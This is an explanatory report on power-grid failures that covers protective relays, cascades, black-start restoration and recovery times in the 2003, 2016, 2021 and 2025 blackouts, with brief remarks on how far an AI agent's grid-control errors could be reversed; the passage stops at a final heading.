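# Irreversible physical damage and long recovery times in infrastructure failures

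## Why some infrastructure failures can be undone and others cannot

Power grids, gas mains and water systems are networks of machines that run continuously and depend on one another. They fail fairly often, but most failures end within hours because automatic devices disconnect the machines before anything breaks. A few failures destroy equipment, and the network may then need months or years to recover.

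Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and by 7:00 the next morning Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that operates Spain's transmission grid, had restored 99.95% of demand. INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* reports that solar plants had disconnected automatically to protect their equipment. Such a fast recovery would hardly have been possible if the collapse had wrecked many power stations. Large power transformers, those rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly enough for a small city), can take much longer to replace. MeriTalk's *GAO Prods DoE to Action on Cyber Risky Grid Transformers* reports a U.S. Department of Energy estimate that replacing them after an attack on the grid's control computers could take years. Replacing one ruined transformer may therefore take far longer than ending a blackout across two countries,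 even if few customers notice the loss.

### How a grid stays steady

A generator converts motion, usually that of a turbine, into electricity at between 10,000 and 25,000 volts. A transformer, which consists of coils of wire around an iron core, then raises the voltage to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance transmission, because the same power needs less current at high voltage and so loses less energy as heat in the wires. Other transformers lower the voltage again near the customers. These figures are for North America and come from the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004).

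Most grids carry alternating current, which completes 60 back-and-forth cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The large rotating generators on a connected grid all turn in step with this frequency. A grid stores very little electricity compared with what it carries, so production has to match use at every moment. When customers use more power than the stations produce, the difference comes from the spinning generators' energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency drops. A surplus speeds them up. Operators schedule power stations hour by hour to follow demand, and automatic controls make small corrections in between.

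Large swings in grid frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. Grids therefore have automatic load shedding, which cuts off blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far so that the remaining generators can supply the rest. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American rules required these systems to be able to drop at least 25 to 30% of the load in steps, with the last step just before generators would start to disconnect automatically.

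Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through the network. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends on the local supply of reactive power, which is the part of the power flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers without doing any net work. Too little reactive power makes the voltage sag, which can damage motors, and past a certain point the voltage collapses. Too much can raise the voltage beyond what the insulation can withstand, causing electricity to arc across it. Generators adjust their reactive output automatically to hold the voltage steady, and operators switch other equipment in and out to help.

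Heat is another limit. Every line and transformer warms as current passes through it, and a hot overhead line stretches and sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits.

### Disconnecting in time

Two devices protect the machines from these stresses. A protective relay measures electrical conditions and signals a circuit breaker to open when they appear dangerous. The circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the full current of a line or machine. This process, called a protective trip, can take less than a tenth of a second. The most common relay on transmission lines compares voltage with current, because a short circuit causes low voltage and high current at the same time.

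A protective trip prevents damage to equipment by cutting off service, but it can overload other equipment. When a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, and any that were already heavily loaded may trip too. In a cascade, the loss of one component overloads or disconnects others in turn. The 2003 blackout is the standard example. Lines in northern Ohio began to disconnect at 15:05, several of them after touching trees, and the remaining lines carried the extra load for an hour. At 16:05:57 an important 345,000-volt line tripped. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, in an area where some 50 million people lived.

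Many of the lines that tripped in those minutes had no short circuit. A severe overload, like a short circuit, combines high current with low voltage, and the relays could not distinguish the two. Most of the generators that disconnected also had no internal fault and tripped because of conditions outside the plant. The Task Force concluded that some had tripped in conditions that did not justify it, which left fewer machines to support the rest of the grid. It advised setting protection tight enough to save the generator but wide enough to keep it connected for as long as possible, though no setting serves both aims perfectly. It also held that no human intervention can stop a cascade once it has started.

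Even an undamaged grid can be slow to restart after a total blackout, because a power station needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. If a neighbouring grid is still running, operators can draw power from it. Otherwise they need a black start, which is a restart using generators, often hydroelectric, that can start by themselves. The operators use the first generator to energise a line, use the line to start a second plant, and then connect customers a block at a time, matching production to use at every step. A mismatch can shut down the partly restored grid again. After the 2003 cascade, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

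### Reset, restart, repair, replace

Infrastructure failures differ in the work that recovery requires, which falls into four grades. A reset returns a device to its working state without anyone touching the hardware. During the 2003 cascade, for example, Ontario and New York separated near Niagara Falls, and three of the lines reconnected automatically six seconds later. This did not prevent Ontario's blackout, because the province by then had far too little generation for its load. A restart brings stopped machines back into service in the right order, as in a black start. A repair fixes damaged equipment in place. A replacement means obtaining another unit, which often has to be built if it is a large transformer.

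Here, a failure is reversible if a reset or restart is enough to end it, and irreversible if it requires repair or replacement. Nobody can undo irreversible damage from a control room, but the damage need not be permanent. Operators can eventually replace a destroyed transformer, for example. Failures that need only repair are the milder irreversible ones, and a simple repair may take less time than a difficult restart.

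A reversible fault can still have lasting consequences if the reset comes too late. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the trouble began. The software was part of the company's control system, which consists of the computers, sensors and links that operators use to monitor and run the network. Support staff restarted individual computers that day, but this did not fix the fault. The alarms came back only after staff shut down and restarted the whole system early the next morning, about twelve hours after the blackout began.

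### What sets the recovery time

Recovery time runs from the failure until service is back, and has five stages. Operators have to find the fault, at least well enough to know which equipment is safe to use. They have to regain control, which requires working computers, communications and switches, and then re-energise the network. If equipment has broken, crews must also repair what they can and replace the rest. Finding the fault does not require a full explanation, which may not be available. The 2003 inquiry had no useful information on why 40% of the generators that went off-line during or after the cascade had done so.

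Some stages can overlap and others cannot, and this matters more than how many there are. Take an invented town that receives all its power through one transformer. Finding the fault takes two hours, regaining control takes one, and re-energising takes three. If the transformer has burned out, crews also need five days to mend the connections around it, but they can do that while the town waits for the new unit. The total is then

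finding + regaining control + the longer of repair and replacement + re-energising.

| Stage | Protective trip only | Transformer destroyed, no spare | Transformer destroyed, spare nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Regain control | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Repair connections | none | 5 days | 5 days |
| Replace transformer | none | 540 days | 10 days |
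| Re-energise | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Recovery time | 6 hours | about 540 days | about 10 days |

Without a spare, the recovery time depends almost entirely on the wait for a new transformer. Doing everything else twice as fast would save the town only three hours, because the repair would take place during the wait anyway. Shortening the wait by a tenth would save 54 days, and having a spare nearby would save more than a year. Utilities have reasons for not keeping one, including the price. They told the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that a large power transformer can cost as much as $10 million.

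If the town instead had two transformers, and either could carry the full load, losing one would cut power for at most the six hours in the first column. The town would then have power for the rest of the 540 days, but no backup. Grid operators usually plan for such losses with the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to stay reliable after losing any one important generator or line. A destroyed machine therefore causes a long outage only when its substitutes are missing too. The main concern is a common-cause loss, in which one cause disables many units at once, so that spares and neighbouring units cannot cover for them.

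### How the damage happens

Operating failures in a network can break equipment in three ways. The simplest is a wrong action that puts more energy into a machine than it can absorb. This happens in an out-of-phase connection, when someone joins a generator to the grid while their voltage waves are out of step. The grid pulls the heavy rotor into line almost instantly, and the shaft and windings take the force. According to the Task Force, even modest losses of step between generators can damage them.

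A false measurement can lead a controller that adds water, gas or power to do the same physical damage, even when the controller works as designed. A pump that runs until a sensor reads "full" will overfill the reservoir if the sensor reads low. A valve that regulates gas pressure will open too far if it receives a reading from the wrong pipe, as happened in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts in 2018. The relays in the 2003 blackout also acted on misleading readings, but a protective relay can only disconnect equipment, so their errors cut off people's electricity while leaving most machines undamaged.

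A power outage can also ruin equipment that depends on electricity. For example, the contents of a furnace can solidify when the heat goes off, or a plant can be damaged when its cooling pumps stop. In these cases, the protective trip that spares the generator causes the damage to the customer's equipment, and the damage depends on how long the outage lasts. Even if the grid is fully restored, power may return too late to save the furnace.

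Damage can also arise in a fourth way, from outside the network. Solar storms and hurricanes destroy grid equipment even when no operator or controller has made a mistake. They can damage many units at once, which is when recovery is slowest.

These distinctions matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools or controls in pursuit of a goal. Anyone who gives an agent control of a grid or gas network needs to know which of its mistakes can be undone. If the worst result of a bad command is a protective trip, people can notice, remove the agent from the controls and restart after hours or days of lost service. If the command destroys a transformer, removing the agent does not repair it, so correcting errors afterwards is not enough. Even reversible failures can leave little time for correction, since the 2003 cascade took only seven minutes. GAO's warning that cyberattacks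 can damage transformers, which MeriTalk quoted, concerns people who intend harm and may try to defeat the protective devices. When an agent makes a mistake, those devices would normally still be working, which is a good reason to expect milder results. That reason is weaker if the agent can alter the devices, or if the harm comes from a false reading that the devices also rely on.

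## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: a cascade that ended in protective trips

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal began with excessively high voltage. No earlier European blackout had happened this way, and engineers had designed the automatic defences for a different kind. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by an Austrian and a Hungarian whose own grids had stayed up. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026) attributes the collapse to several weaknesses acting together, with no single root cause.

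### The half-hour before the collapse

The trouble started with oscillations, in which power surges back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, describes two episodes. In the first, from 12:03 to 12:08, each cycle on the Iberian grid took about 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced the oscillation to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, each cycle took five seconds. European operators are familiar with this slower oscillation, in which large areas of the continental grid swing against each other.

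Operators in Spain and France followed a joint protocol, connecting more transmission lines inside Spain and reducing Spain's power exports. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, puts the total cuts at 1,300 megawatts (MW) to France and 545 MW to Portugal. The oscillations died away, but the same steps raised the voltage.

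The voltage rose because the grid had a surplus of reactive power. Lines consume reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. When exports fell, the lines towards France carried less, and the newly connected lines spread the remaining flow more thinly. The cuts also fell mainly on solar plants in the south. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the real power they produced, so they absorbed less when they reduced their output.

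Operators could also use shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They had switched some off because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down, and they had to switch them back on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service. Red Eléctrica had also asked for a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to help hold the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

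How much these steps contributed is disputed. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) simulates the grid as it stood at 12:30 and estimates how much generation it could lose before the voltage became uncontrollable. At one southern substation the margin was 1,268 MW. It would have been 2,964 MW without the previous half-hour's switching of lines and reactors, or 2,758 MW if the five gas-fired units that ran in Andalusia two days later had been running. Without the switching, however, the oscillations would have continued. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the utilities Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned Rouco's work and Red Eléctrica blames conventional power stations for absorbing too little reactive power. The panel found weaknesses on both sides.

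### Thirty seconds

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected on overvoltage protection, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar generation. Those plants had also been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage at the nearby transmission substation, which had been below 418 kilovolts (kV), rose to 424 kV. At 12:33:16, 727 MW disconnected in the province of Badajoz, and about a second later another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Each loss reduced both the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines running north, so the voltage rose again and pushed more plants over their limits.

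The three losses add up to 2,010 MW. Spanish operating rules, which Rouco cites, require the grid to survive the loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit, so the missing power alone should not have brought the grid down.

With so much generation gone, the frequency started to fall and France supplied more and more of the difference. Imports peaked at 12:33:19, when the Iberian generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21 relays had opened every alternating-current line to France and Morocco. The one remaining link, a direct-current line, kept exporting 1,000 MW from Spain until voltages collapsed three seconds later, because operators had fixed its flow during the oscillations. By 12:33:27, half a minute after the Granada trip, the main Spanish grid had lost all power.

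Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). European incident rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal did not count as a violation.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

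As the frequency fell, the Spanish and Portuguese load-shedding schemes worked as designed, disconnecting the pumps that fill hydroelectric reservoirs, then large industrial customers and whole districts. This reduced the power shortage, but it also took load off the lines, which raised the voltage. The higher voltage tripped more generators, and the frequency fell further.

Rouco contrasts this with 17 December 2001, when Spain came close to a more familiar kind of collapse. Demand had risen beyond what the local reactive power could support, the voltage sagged, and shedding load brought it back up. Red Eléctrica holds that load shedding in 2025 instead spread the high voltage into northern Spain. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, says only that the shedding may have made the overvoltage worse.

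More spinning mass would not have prevented the blackout. Heavy rotors slow the fall in frequency, but in the panel's simulations Iberia still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe because the generators disconnected too quickly. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors and defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes as well as to frequency.

### How local protection saves the machines

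As the grid collapsed, relays disconnected its machines one by one. Each large generator, transformer and line has its own relays, which operate without instruction from the control room.

The main kinds of protective relay guard against different stresses. Overvoltage relays protect insulation, overcurrent relays protect windings from heat, and frequency relays protect turbine blades from vibration. Loss-of-synchronism relays separate machines or regions that have fallen out of step, before repeated surges strain shafts and windings. In Iberia, overvoltage protection at Granada, frequency protection on the lines to Morocco and loss-of-synchronism protection on the lines to France all operated within half a minute.

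Speed matters because damage builds up with time. The heat that a current releases in a winding is

heat = current² × resistance × time.

Heating rises with the square of the current, so a short-circuit current ten times the normal one heats a winding a hundred times as fast. If the breaker opens after a tenth of a second instead of ten seconds, the winding takes in only a hundredth of the heat. No operator could react that quickly. In the last moments of the Spanish collapse, four nuclear generators and two gas-fired units tripped within one second.

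The same independence makes cascades worse. A relay at a solar plant measures conditions only at that plant, so it disconnects the plant regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. In Iberia, each trip protected one installation from high voltage but raised the voltage for the others.

### Trips that came too early

Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in most of Europe, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which many generators could disconnect. Some plants also tripped sooner than the rules allowed. Red Eléctrica calls the Granada trip incorrect, because the voltage where the plants joined the transmission grid was still within limits. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips in the cascade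 broke the applicable requirements. Some relays tripped without delay, using voltages measured away from the point of connection.

A trip can break the grid rules and still respond to a real danger. Many Spanish solar and wind plants connect to the 400 kV grid through a shared substation, where a transformer links the grid to a 220 kV network. The transformer adjusts the ratio between the two voltages in mechanical steps, which take time. EPRI found that the voltage on the 400 kV side sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, probably too fast for the steps to follow. The voltage on the 220 kV side could then have become dangerously high while the main grid was still within its limits. Red Eléctrica infers much the same mechanism but holds the plants responsible for it. If a relay had not tripped on the high reading, the plant would have stayed connected at some risk to its equipment.

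There is little evidence about individual trips. EPRI, whose review Iberdrola and Endesa also paid for, notes that many of the devices that tripped early left no high-resolution recordings. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that in October 2025 the panel still did not know the cause of most of the trips around 12:33:17.

Whether waiting would have been safe depends on how much voltage the equipment could withstand, and for how long. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reports that the panel wants grid operators to check protection settings, including minimum time delays, against those limits. If the equipment can withstand a brief spike, a short delay keeps the plant connected at little risk. Otherwise the plant should trip immediately, and the grid must be able to operate without it.

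### What broke in 2025 and in 2003

Red Eléctrica's account describes the collapse trip by trip and mentions no damaged equipment. This is weak evidence that nothing was damaged, since the report is about causes and most of the machines belonged to other companies. The overnight recovery, which crews began with power from France, Morocco and hydroelectric stations, is better evidence against widespread damage. Power Magazine's list of what slowed the recovery includes failed voice links and generators that were hard to start, but no broken machinery. A few damaged units could have gone unnoticed, though, if others took over their work. High voltage was still a threat, and EPRI warns that exceeding voltage limits puts grid, power station and customer equipment at risk.

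In the 2003 North American blackout, lines carried too much current and the voltage fell instead of rising, so shedding load would have helped correct it. That blackout also had a more obvious starting point, contact between lines and trees. NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, blamed this contact in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) on the organisations responsible for keeping trees clear of the wires. Red Eléctrica found no short circuit or switching error that clearly started the Iberian collapse. The table's load figure for 2003 comes from the official inquiry's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), and the Iberian figure is the sum of the two national losses that Digital Substation gives.

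| | Iberia, 2025 | North America, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage during the cascade | Too high | Too low |
| Load lost | About 31,500 MW | About 61,800 MW |
| Length of the fast cascade | About 30 seconds | About 7 minutes |
| Longest waits for power | Up to 16 hours | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States |
| Further shortages | None in the accounts above | Rolling blackouts in Ontario for over a week |

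In both the 2003 and 2025 blackouts, protective trips turned a disturbance into a blackout but kept most of the machines fit to restart. Recovery took longer in 2003, but four days is far too short to build and install a large power transformer, so the delays must reflect restarting and repair much more than replacement.

### When protection fails to prevent damage

This pattern depends on protection that works, has suitable settings and measures the harmful stress. If staff have switched a relay off for maintenance, or its circuit breaker jams, the machine stays connected to whatever is damaging it. Engineers usually install backup relays for this reason, but backups often act later and disconnect a larger part of the network.

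A relay that is set too loosely lets the machine it protects overheat or its insulation fail. Wrong settings are especially dangerous when many plants share them. The Iberian plants that tripped too early did so within seconds of one another, and a shared setting that was too loose could damage just as many machines at once.

Relays can also act on wrong measurements. During the Iberian collapse, a 220 kV line near Madrid tripped because an instrument at one end gave a wrong voltage for one of the line's three conductors. The error did not damage the equipment. If the instrument had read too low during an overvoltage, the relay would not have tripped the line, and the insulation would have remained under stress.

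Ordinary relays do not measure some stresses. Geomagnetically induced current can heat parts of a transformer that an overcurrent relay does not monitor. An out-of-phase connection can strain a generator's shaft before any breaker has time to open. Grid protection also does not protect a customer's smelter that needs continuous power.

An AI agent running the Spanish grid that day could have taken the same approved steps against the oscillations and contributed to the same blackout, and the protective relays would still have limited the damage. But an agent allowed to change protection settings across many plants could remove that safeguard with one mistaken update, and the error might go unnoticed until the next disturbance.

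## Restarting a dead grid: South Australia in 2016, Texas in 2021, Iberia in 2025

Even if its machines survive a blackout, a grid has to be restarted, and how long that takes depends heavily on whether outside help is available. In Iberia in 2025, operators rebuilt the transmission grid in under 16 hours with help from France and Morocco. In South Australia in 2016, both power stations under contract to restart the grid failed to do so, and operators used a link from the neighbouring state of Victoria instead. Texas came within minutes of a total blackout during a winter storm in February 2021. It had only weak links to its neighbours, and many of its black-start units had trouble during the storm.

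### From one generator to a whole grid

Hydroelectric stations suit a black start because they need little more than enough power to open the gates that let water into the turbine, and a battery or small diesel engine can supply that. Some gas turbines can start in a similar way. FERC, the U.S. federal energy regulator, calls such units critical to restoring service after a total blackout.

Most large power stations cannot start without outside power. A steam plant has to pump water into its boiler before it can raise steam, and a nuclear plant also has to keep coolant moving through the reactor. *From Darkness to Light* (2025), an article on the trade site CleanTechnica, says that a nuclear plant needs about a tenth of its rated capacity for such tasks, and a combined-cycle gas plant 5 to 10%. Combined-cycle plants use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. By that rough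 rule, a 1,000 MW nuclear plant would need around 100 MW from outside before it could deliver any power.

The restart then goes as follows:

1. Operators check which equipment is safe to use and open circuit breakers around it, so that power reaches one piece of the network at a time.
2. They start the black-start unit and connect a small block of customers, because a large turbine is hard to control with almost no load.
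3. They energise a route from that unit to a larger power station. Engineers call this route the cranking path.
4. The larger station starts its pumps and fans, then its turbine, and joins the first unit. Together they form an island, a small grid with its own frequency.
5. Operators add customers block by block, and the generators raise their output to match each time.
6. When two islands are steady, operators bring them to the same frequency and voltage, wait until the voltage waves are in step, and close a breaker between them.

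The early steps are the slowest, since each relies on one or two machines. Slides from the CIGRE US National Committee (2019), the American branch of an association of grid engineers, describe how the Arizona utility Salt River Project simulated several cranking paths. On one path, the operators would energise a transformer and connect 20 MW of customers before energising 42.8 miles of 230 kV line. On another path of similar length, which led to a nuclear station, they would also connect 20 MW of load before the long line. The study also found that a standard computer model of a turbine's speed control was not good enough for black-start simulations, so engineers who rely on such a model could approve a path that would fail in practice.

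Operators choose black-start units with such failures in mind. PJM (2013), which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, listed factors to weigh, including the length of the cranking path, the switching it requires, the reliability of the fuel supply and the unit's test record. PJM (2020) required at least two critical black-start units in each zone with critical load, since either a unit or the line leading out of it might fail. The units had to have enough capacity for that load plus a 10% margin.

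### What brings an island down

The first difficulty is controlling the voltage. As in Iberia before the collapse, lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, and on a long line it rises towards the far end. A full grid has many generators to absorb the surplus reactive power, but a new island may have only one. If that generator cannot absorb enough, overvoltage relays disconnect the line or the generator. In the Arizona study, overvoltage was a concern on long 230 kV and 500 kV lines. Connecting some customers first helps hold the voltage down.

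Frequency is harder to hold because each block of customers adds its demand all at once, while a turbine takes seconds to raise its output. In the meantime, the spinning rotor supplies the difference and slows down. Suppose an isolated 50 Hz grid has a single hydroelectric generator. Its rotor stores 800 megajoules at normal speed, and its turbine can raise its output by 5 MW every second. Operators then connect a 10 MW block.

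The turbine catches up after two seconds. The shortfall begins at 10 MW and shrinks steadily to zero, so it averages 5 MW, and the rotor gives up 10 megajoules, or 1.25% of its store. The stored energy varies with the square of the speed, so a loss of 1.25% slows the rotor by about half as much, 0.625%. The frequency falls by about 0.31 Hz. In general,

dip = normal frequency × block² ÷ (4 × stored energy × ramp rate),

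where the ramp rate is the speed at which the turbine raises its output. Doubling the block makes the dip four times as deep. Adding a second identical generator doubles both the stored energy and the ramp rate, which cuts the dip to a quarter.

| Block connected | Lowest frequency, one generator | Lowest frequency, two generators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 49.69 Hz | 49.92 Hz |
| 15 MW | 49.30 Hz | 49.82 Hz |
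| 20 MW | 48.75 Hz | 49.69 Hz |
| 30 MW | 47.19 Hz | 49.30 Hz |

INESC TEC cites a European proposal that generators should be able to stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz for at least half an hour. A 30 MW block takes the single generator below that range, where its relays may disconnect it and black out the island again. With two generators, the same block keeps the frequency within the range. This arithmetic leaves out the short delay before turbines respond, which deepens the dip, and the fact that many motors use less power as they slow, which makes it shallower.

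Operators also cannot be sure how much power a block will draw. Normally, thermostats switch a district's refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners on and off at different times, so only some run at any moment. After hours without power, nearly all of them start together, and their motors draw an extra surge as they start. Engineers call this cold load pickup. If a district that normally uses 15 MW briefly draws 30 MW, the single generator in the example trips, whereas 15 MW would have caused only a tolerable dip. Operators therefore begin with small blocks and allow for more load than usual.

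An island can also have too much power. Rooftop solar panels reconnect automatically soon after the voltage returns and supply part of the load that the operators had counted on. On a sunny afternoon, their output can push a small island's frequency above its upper limit.

### Iberia: two strategies on one afternoon

After the cascade of 28 April 2025, Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later, while Portugal began with two of its own plants and drew on Spanish lines afterwards (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

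Restarting a grid through a line from a working neighbour avoids most of the difficulties of restarting it in isolation. The continental European grid has so many spinning generators that connecting a 30 MW block of load barely changes its frequency. Iberia also got help quickly. Sizzltek's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, puts the first live line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04.

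Spain's own islands were less successful. By 15:30, eight were running, but some first attempts had failed and certain lines had tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Power Magazine lists failed restarts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, all of which operators had to re-energise from neighbouring zones. Some black-start units were hard to start, and renewable generation that operators could not control made islands unstable. These failures slowed the recovery, but neighbouring areas that already had power limited the delay.

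To restart its grid, Portugal depended on the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric station and the Tapada do Outeiro gas-fired station. The national grid operator, REN (2025), planned to restore the area around each station first and then move outwards, giving priority to hospitals, security forces, airports and transport. Tapada do Outeiro supplied parts of Greater Porto. INESC TEC reports that operators added load in steps of about 5 MW, then 10 MW and later 30 MW, since a larger island can take a larger block of load. Even so, parts of the restored system collapsed again.

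At 18:36, six hours after the blackout began, a line from Spain resynchronised Portugal with the European grid. By about 22:00, REN had energised 85 of its 89 substations and switching stations, and about 2.5 million customers had power. Spain had energised 421 of 680 substations (62%) but was meeting only 43.3% of demand. A live substation can supply customers only if there is enough generation and the distribution company is ready to connect them. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00.

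Failed phone links slowed the restart. Voice systems broke down at distribution companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' systems kept running. All of them have to coordinate closely during a restart, because when a control room wants a distribution company to connect 10 MW of demand, it also has to know that the power station is ready to supply it. The expert panel that investigated the blackout recommended that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication and measurement links that do not rely on public telephone networks.

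Bialek (2026) judged the restoration relatively quick, at up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours. Bialek's judgement seems fair for a system of this size, but much of the speed was due to the French and Moroccan links. The failed islands suggest that Spain would have needed considerably longer without them.

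Portugal's regulator responded by ordering REN to contract two more black-start plants, the Baixo Sabor and Alqueva hydroelectric stations. AMAN Alliance reports that they were due to be ready on 1 January 2026. Pedro Amaral Jorge, quoted by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026), objected that more black-start plants make the restart more complex and could cause another failure during recovery. More islands do require operators to synchronise grids more often. But they also leave a live area nearby to restart from when one island fails, which is how Spain recovered six regions. Spain's experience supports adding the plants, provided the operators rehearse using them together.

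### South Australia: the contracted units fail

On 28 September 2016, a storm damaged four transmission lines in South Australia and power stations disconnected. To replace the lost generation, far more power flowed through the Heywood interconnector, the link to Victoria. Its protective relays then disconnected it, and the whole state lost power.

Australia's market operator, AEMO, pays certain generators to be ready for a black start. AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, describes them as a backup with "dependable restart capability". South Australia had two such contracts, with the Quarantine and Mintaro power stations. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that technical problems prevented Quarantine from providing the service and a separate fault made Mintaro unavailable.

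AEMO and the transmission company ElectraNet had also planned to use the Heywood interconnector, and they brought in power from Victoria through it. The restart began at 16:30, and the first customers had power by 19:00. Operators had restored 40% of the load that the damaged network could still serve by 20:30, and 80 to 90% by midnight.

The failed units made little difference to this timetable. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) reports AEMO's finding that the large Torrens Island power station could probably have restarted about an hour earlier if the Quarantine unit had worked. If the storm had also cut the link to Victoria, the state would have had neither outside power nor a working contracted restart service.

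Some customers waited much longer because the fallen lines needed repair. ElectraNet put up temporary towers and could meet all demand only from late on 12 October, according to a summary of an AEMO report on APO, an online library of policy documents. The restart brought back most of the state in about eight hours, but the repairs needed for full recovery took two weeks.

According to the same AEMO report, both contracted stations had passed their restart tests earlier that year. A pass shows that a unit worked on the day of the test, but it gives less assurance about how the unit will behave on a disrupted network after a storm.

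### Texas: four minutes and 37 seconds

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, power stations across Texas were shutting down because they had frozen or run short of fuel, while demand for heating rose. At 1:20 a.m., the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, began ordering utilities to cut off customers. The grid's frequency still fell from its normal 60 Hz to below 59.4 Hz.

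Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) gives the sequence of cuts. ERCOT had already cut 2,000 MW when the frequency crossed 59.4 Hz. It ordered another 3,000 MW cut, but the frequency dipped again, to 59.302 Hz. At 1:55 ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW cut, and two minutes later the frequency was back around 59.7 Hz. A last cut of 2,000 MW at 2:00 brought it to 60.1 Hz. The cuts total 10,500 MW.

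The widely quoted margin of four minutes and 37 seconds in Texas comes from a time limit on generators. S&P Global (2021) reports that the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. More generators would have disconnected at nine minutes, so the margin is how much longer the grid could have stayed below 59.4 Hz before the next round of trips. A deeper fall could have left less time, and some generators might have stayed on beyond the limit. ERCOT (2021) was more cautious in its written answers to Congress, saying that the system could have blacked out if operators had not cut substantial demand.

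FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry with NERC, found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of the grid's record winter demand for 2021, was out for more than two days. Operators across Texas and the neighbouring region cut 23,418 MW of load, the largest such cut in U.S. history.

A total blackout would have required a black start in the same weather. Texas had 28 black-start units, all of which ran mainly on natural gas. According to the press article *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, the joint inquiry found that 82% of them, which works out to 23 units, had an outage or ran at reduced output at some point during the storm. *Texas' "failsafe" generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe* (2021) attributes these problems to fuel shortages at some units and cold damage at others.

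The 82% covers the whole storm and includes units that were only producing less than usual and might still have been able to start a neighbouring unit, so more than five may have been able to work at 1:55 that morning. Still, the cold had hit both the grid and its means of restarting at the same time. This is a common-cause loss, and keeping 28 units instead of ten gives little protection against it if they all burn the same fuel.

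### How long would Texas have taken?

ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, said that a black start could have taken weeks, according to Audacy's *ERCOT says Texas was minutes away from statewide blackout*. T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical* attributes a longer estimate, weeks or even months, to ERCOT's leadership. Neither estimate was tested, because the statewide blackout did not happen, and both came from managers defending the decision to cut power to millions of people.

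A restart in Texas would still probably have been slow. Iberia and South Australia could draw on large working grids next to them, while Texas runs separately from its neighbours and has only small direct-current links to them. Operators would have depended mainly on the gas-fired units. Homes that had gone cold would have drawn far more power than usual when reconnected, so operators would have had to reconnect fewer customers in each of the first steps. With 34,000 MW out of action, even a rebuilt grid could not have served everyone until the frozen plants and their fuel supply recovered.

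Magness also said that the extra trips could have damaged generating units across the grid, in which case recovery would have included repairs. The restart would have been slow even without that damage. After the 2003 blackout, parts of the United States waited four days for power, even though no plants were frozen and working grids were nearby. Several days therefore seems a reasonable minimum for Texas. Weeks is plausible, depending on how many black-start units worked and how soon the gas supply returned.

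### What limits the speed of a restart

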